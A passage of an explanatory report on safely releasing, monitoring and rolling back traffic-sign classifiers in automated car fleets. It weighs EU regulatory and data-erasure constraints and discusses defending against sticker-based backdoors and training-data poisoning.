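Rare faults can also go undetected in a small first stage. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known school-bus violation about a week, or roughly two million miles, after most of the fleet had the faulty release. A trial on 5% of the cars for two weeks would have covered about 200,000 miles. If the fault caused one violation per two million miles, the trial would have had about a 10% chance of recording one. This is a rough estimate from a single event, but it suggests that a first stage with no recorded violations is weak evidence that a release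 handles rare situations safely.

A staged release is weaker still against a backdoor. An attacker who knows about the stages can wait until the whole fleet has the model before putting a sticker on a sign. Staged release therefore mainly protects against accidental damage, such as a deletion that makes the classifier worse at reading signs in rain.

### Monitor the model on the road

A car that misreads a stop sign doesn't know that it has done so, so monitoring needs something to compare the label with. The company can look for these events:

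- The map records a stop sign, but the classifier reads something else.
- The driver brakes to a halt where the software read a speed limit.
- The label changes several times during one approach.
- A second model in the car, trained on different data, disagrees with the first.

The company should group these events by location. A sticker on one stop sign would affect every car that passes it, while random errors would be spread across many signs. If cars misread 0.1% of signs at random and 20 cars pass a given sign, the chance that at least two misread it is about 0.02%. Across 100,000 signs, this would produce about 19 false alarms, few enough for people to check photographs or visit the signs. In practice, errors also cluster at dirty or damaged signs, so there would be more alarms than this, but those signs need attention too.

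Location records can be personal data, and Regulation 155 requires monitoring of vehicle data to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent. The company can reduce the privacy risk by sending only the sign's location, the two conflicting labels and the model version, without an account number. It should also keep images from these alarms out of the training set unless they pass the usual checks, because an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose to get images into it.

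The company needs to plan in advance how it will respond to problems found by monitoring. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the automated-driving rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A bad classifier is one such failure, because thousands of cars can have the same fault on the same day. The plan should specify who can stop a release, how many confirmed errors trigger a stop, and what each car will do.

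### Roll back without restoring erased data

Under Regulation 156, a vehicle that updates over the air must be able to restore the previous version (rollback), or enter a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover a model with a backdoor, which installs normally, so the manufacturer has to plan its withdrawal separately.

The threats listed in Regulation 155 include an attacker rolling a car back to old software with known weaknesses, so a car should refuse older version numbers. To withdraw a model, the company can reissue the earlier weights as a new release, with a higher version number and a new signature.

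Deletion also complicates a return to the previous model, because that model learned from the data the company has just removed. If data-protection law requires the company to remove that data from its models too, putting the old model back into use would undo the deletion. This problem doesn't arise if the training images were bare sign crops that weren't personal data, or if the old model counts as anonymous. Otherwise, retraining the old model without the deleted records doesn't help, because that is how the company produced the faulty model.

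The company has three realistic options:

| Option | Erasure | Safety | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fallback model | No conflict | Known performance, if the company keeps testing it | Probably less accurate on rare signs |
| Restricted function | No conflict | Removes the classifier's influence on the car | Loses a feature that drivers or the law may require |
| Temporary retention of the old model | Needs a legal basis | Restores the model that the company tested most recently | May be unlawful, and must end by a fixed date |

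A clean fallback is a separate model that the company trains only on data nobody can ask it to delete, such as images from its own test cars with faces and number plates removed. Customers' deletion requests don't change this model, and customers can't plant images in its training data, though a supplier might if the company uses bought data. The same model can run silently during a staged release to provide the second set of predictions for monitoring. The drawback is that the company has to train an extra model and retest it whenever other parts of the car's software change. Without retesting, the fallback could fail as Waymo's existing feature did after a change elsewhere.

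Restricting the function is usually the fastest response. A carmaker could turn off braking for stop signs, though drivers who rely on it need a clear warning first. An operator of driverless taxis could keep them away from junctions with stop signs. The restriction may affect type approval. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit and often uses a camera to read signs. If the same classifier reads stop signs and speed limits, turning it off could disable this mandatory feature. Restricting only the response to stop signs avoids this problem.

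Keeping the old model temporarily is attractive because it has already worked on the road, but the legal basis is difficult. The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, and a carmaker might point to the rollback duty in Regulation 156. But the carmaker can also meet that duty by putting the vehicle in a safe state, so the duty doesn't clearly require the old model. The GDPR's exception for legal claims could justify keeping a locked copy as evidence, but it is a much weaker basis for letting cars drive with that copy again.

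The company can avoid part of this conflict by completing the release before the deadline for answering the request. For example, it could finish retraining and testing ten days after a request arrives, release the model in stages over the next two weeks, and delete the old model by day 30. The old model would be available during the early stages, when faults from accidental damage are most likely to appear. This schedule is tight, and it doesn't fit requests that have waited several weeks for the next batch. It also offers no protection against a backdoor that an attacker uses in the third month.

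Cars may keep the old model after the company deletes its copy. Many store two versions of their software so that they can switch back if an installation fails, and some stay parked without a connection for months. The update should overwrite the old model once the new one has run successfully for a set time, and the release log should list the cars that still have the old model.

For a driverless car, the clean fallback is the best choice, because the car needs to read signs and has no driver to take over. For supervised assistance, a company can restrict the function within hours and then install the fallback. Either way, engineers should practise the withdrawal on test cars before the first release and measure how long it takes to reach nearly every car. If 90% of a 100,000-car fleet receives the replacement in two days, 10,000 cars are still driving with the faulty model on the third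 day.
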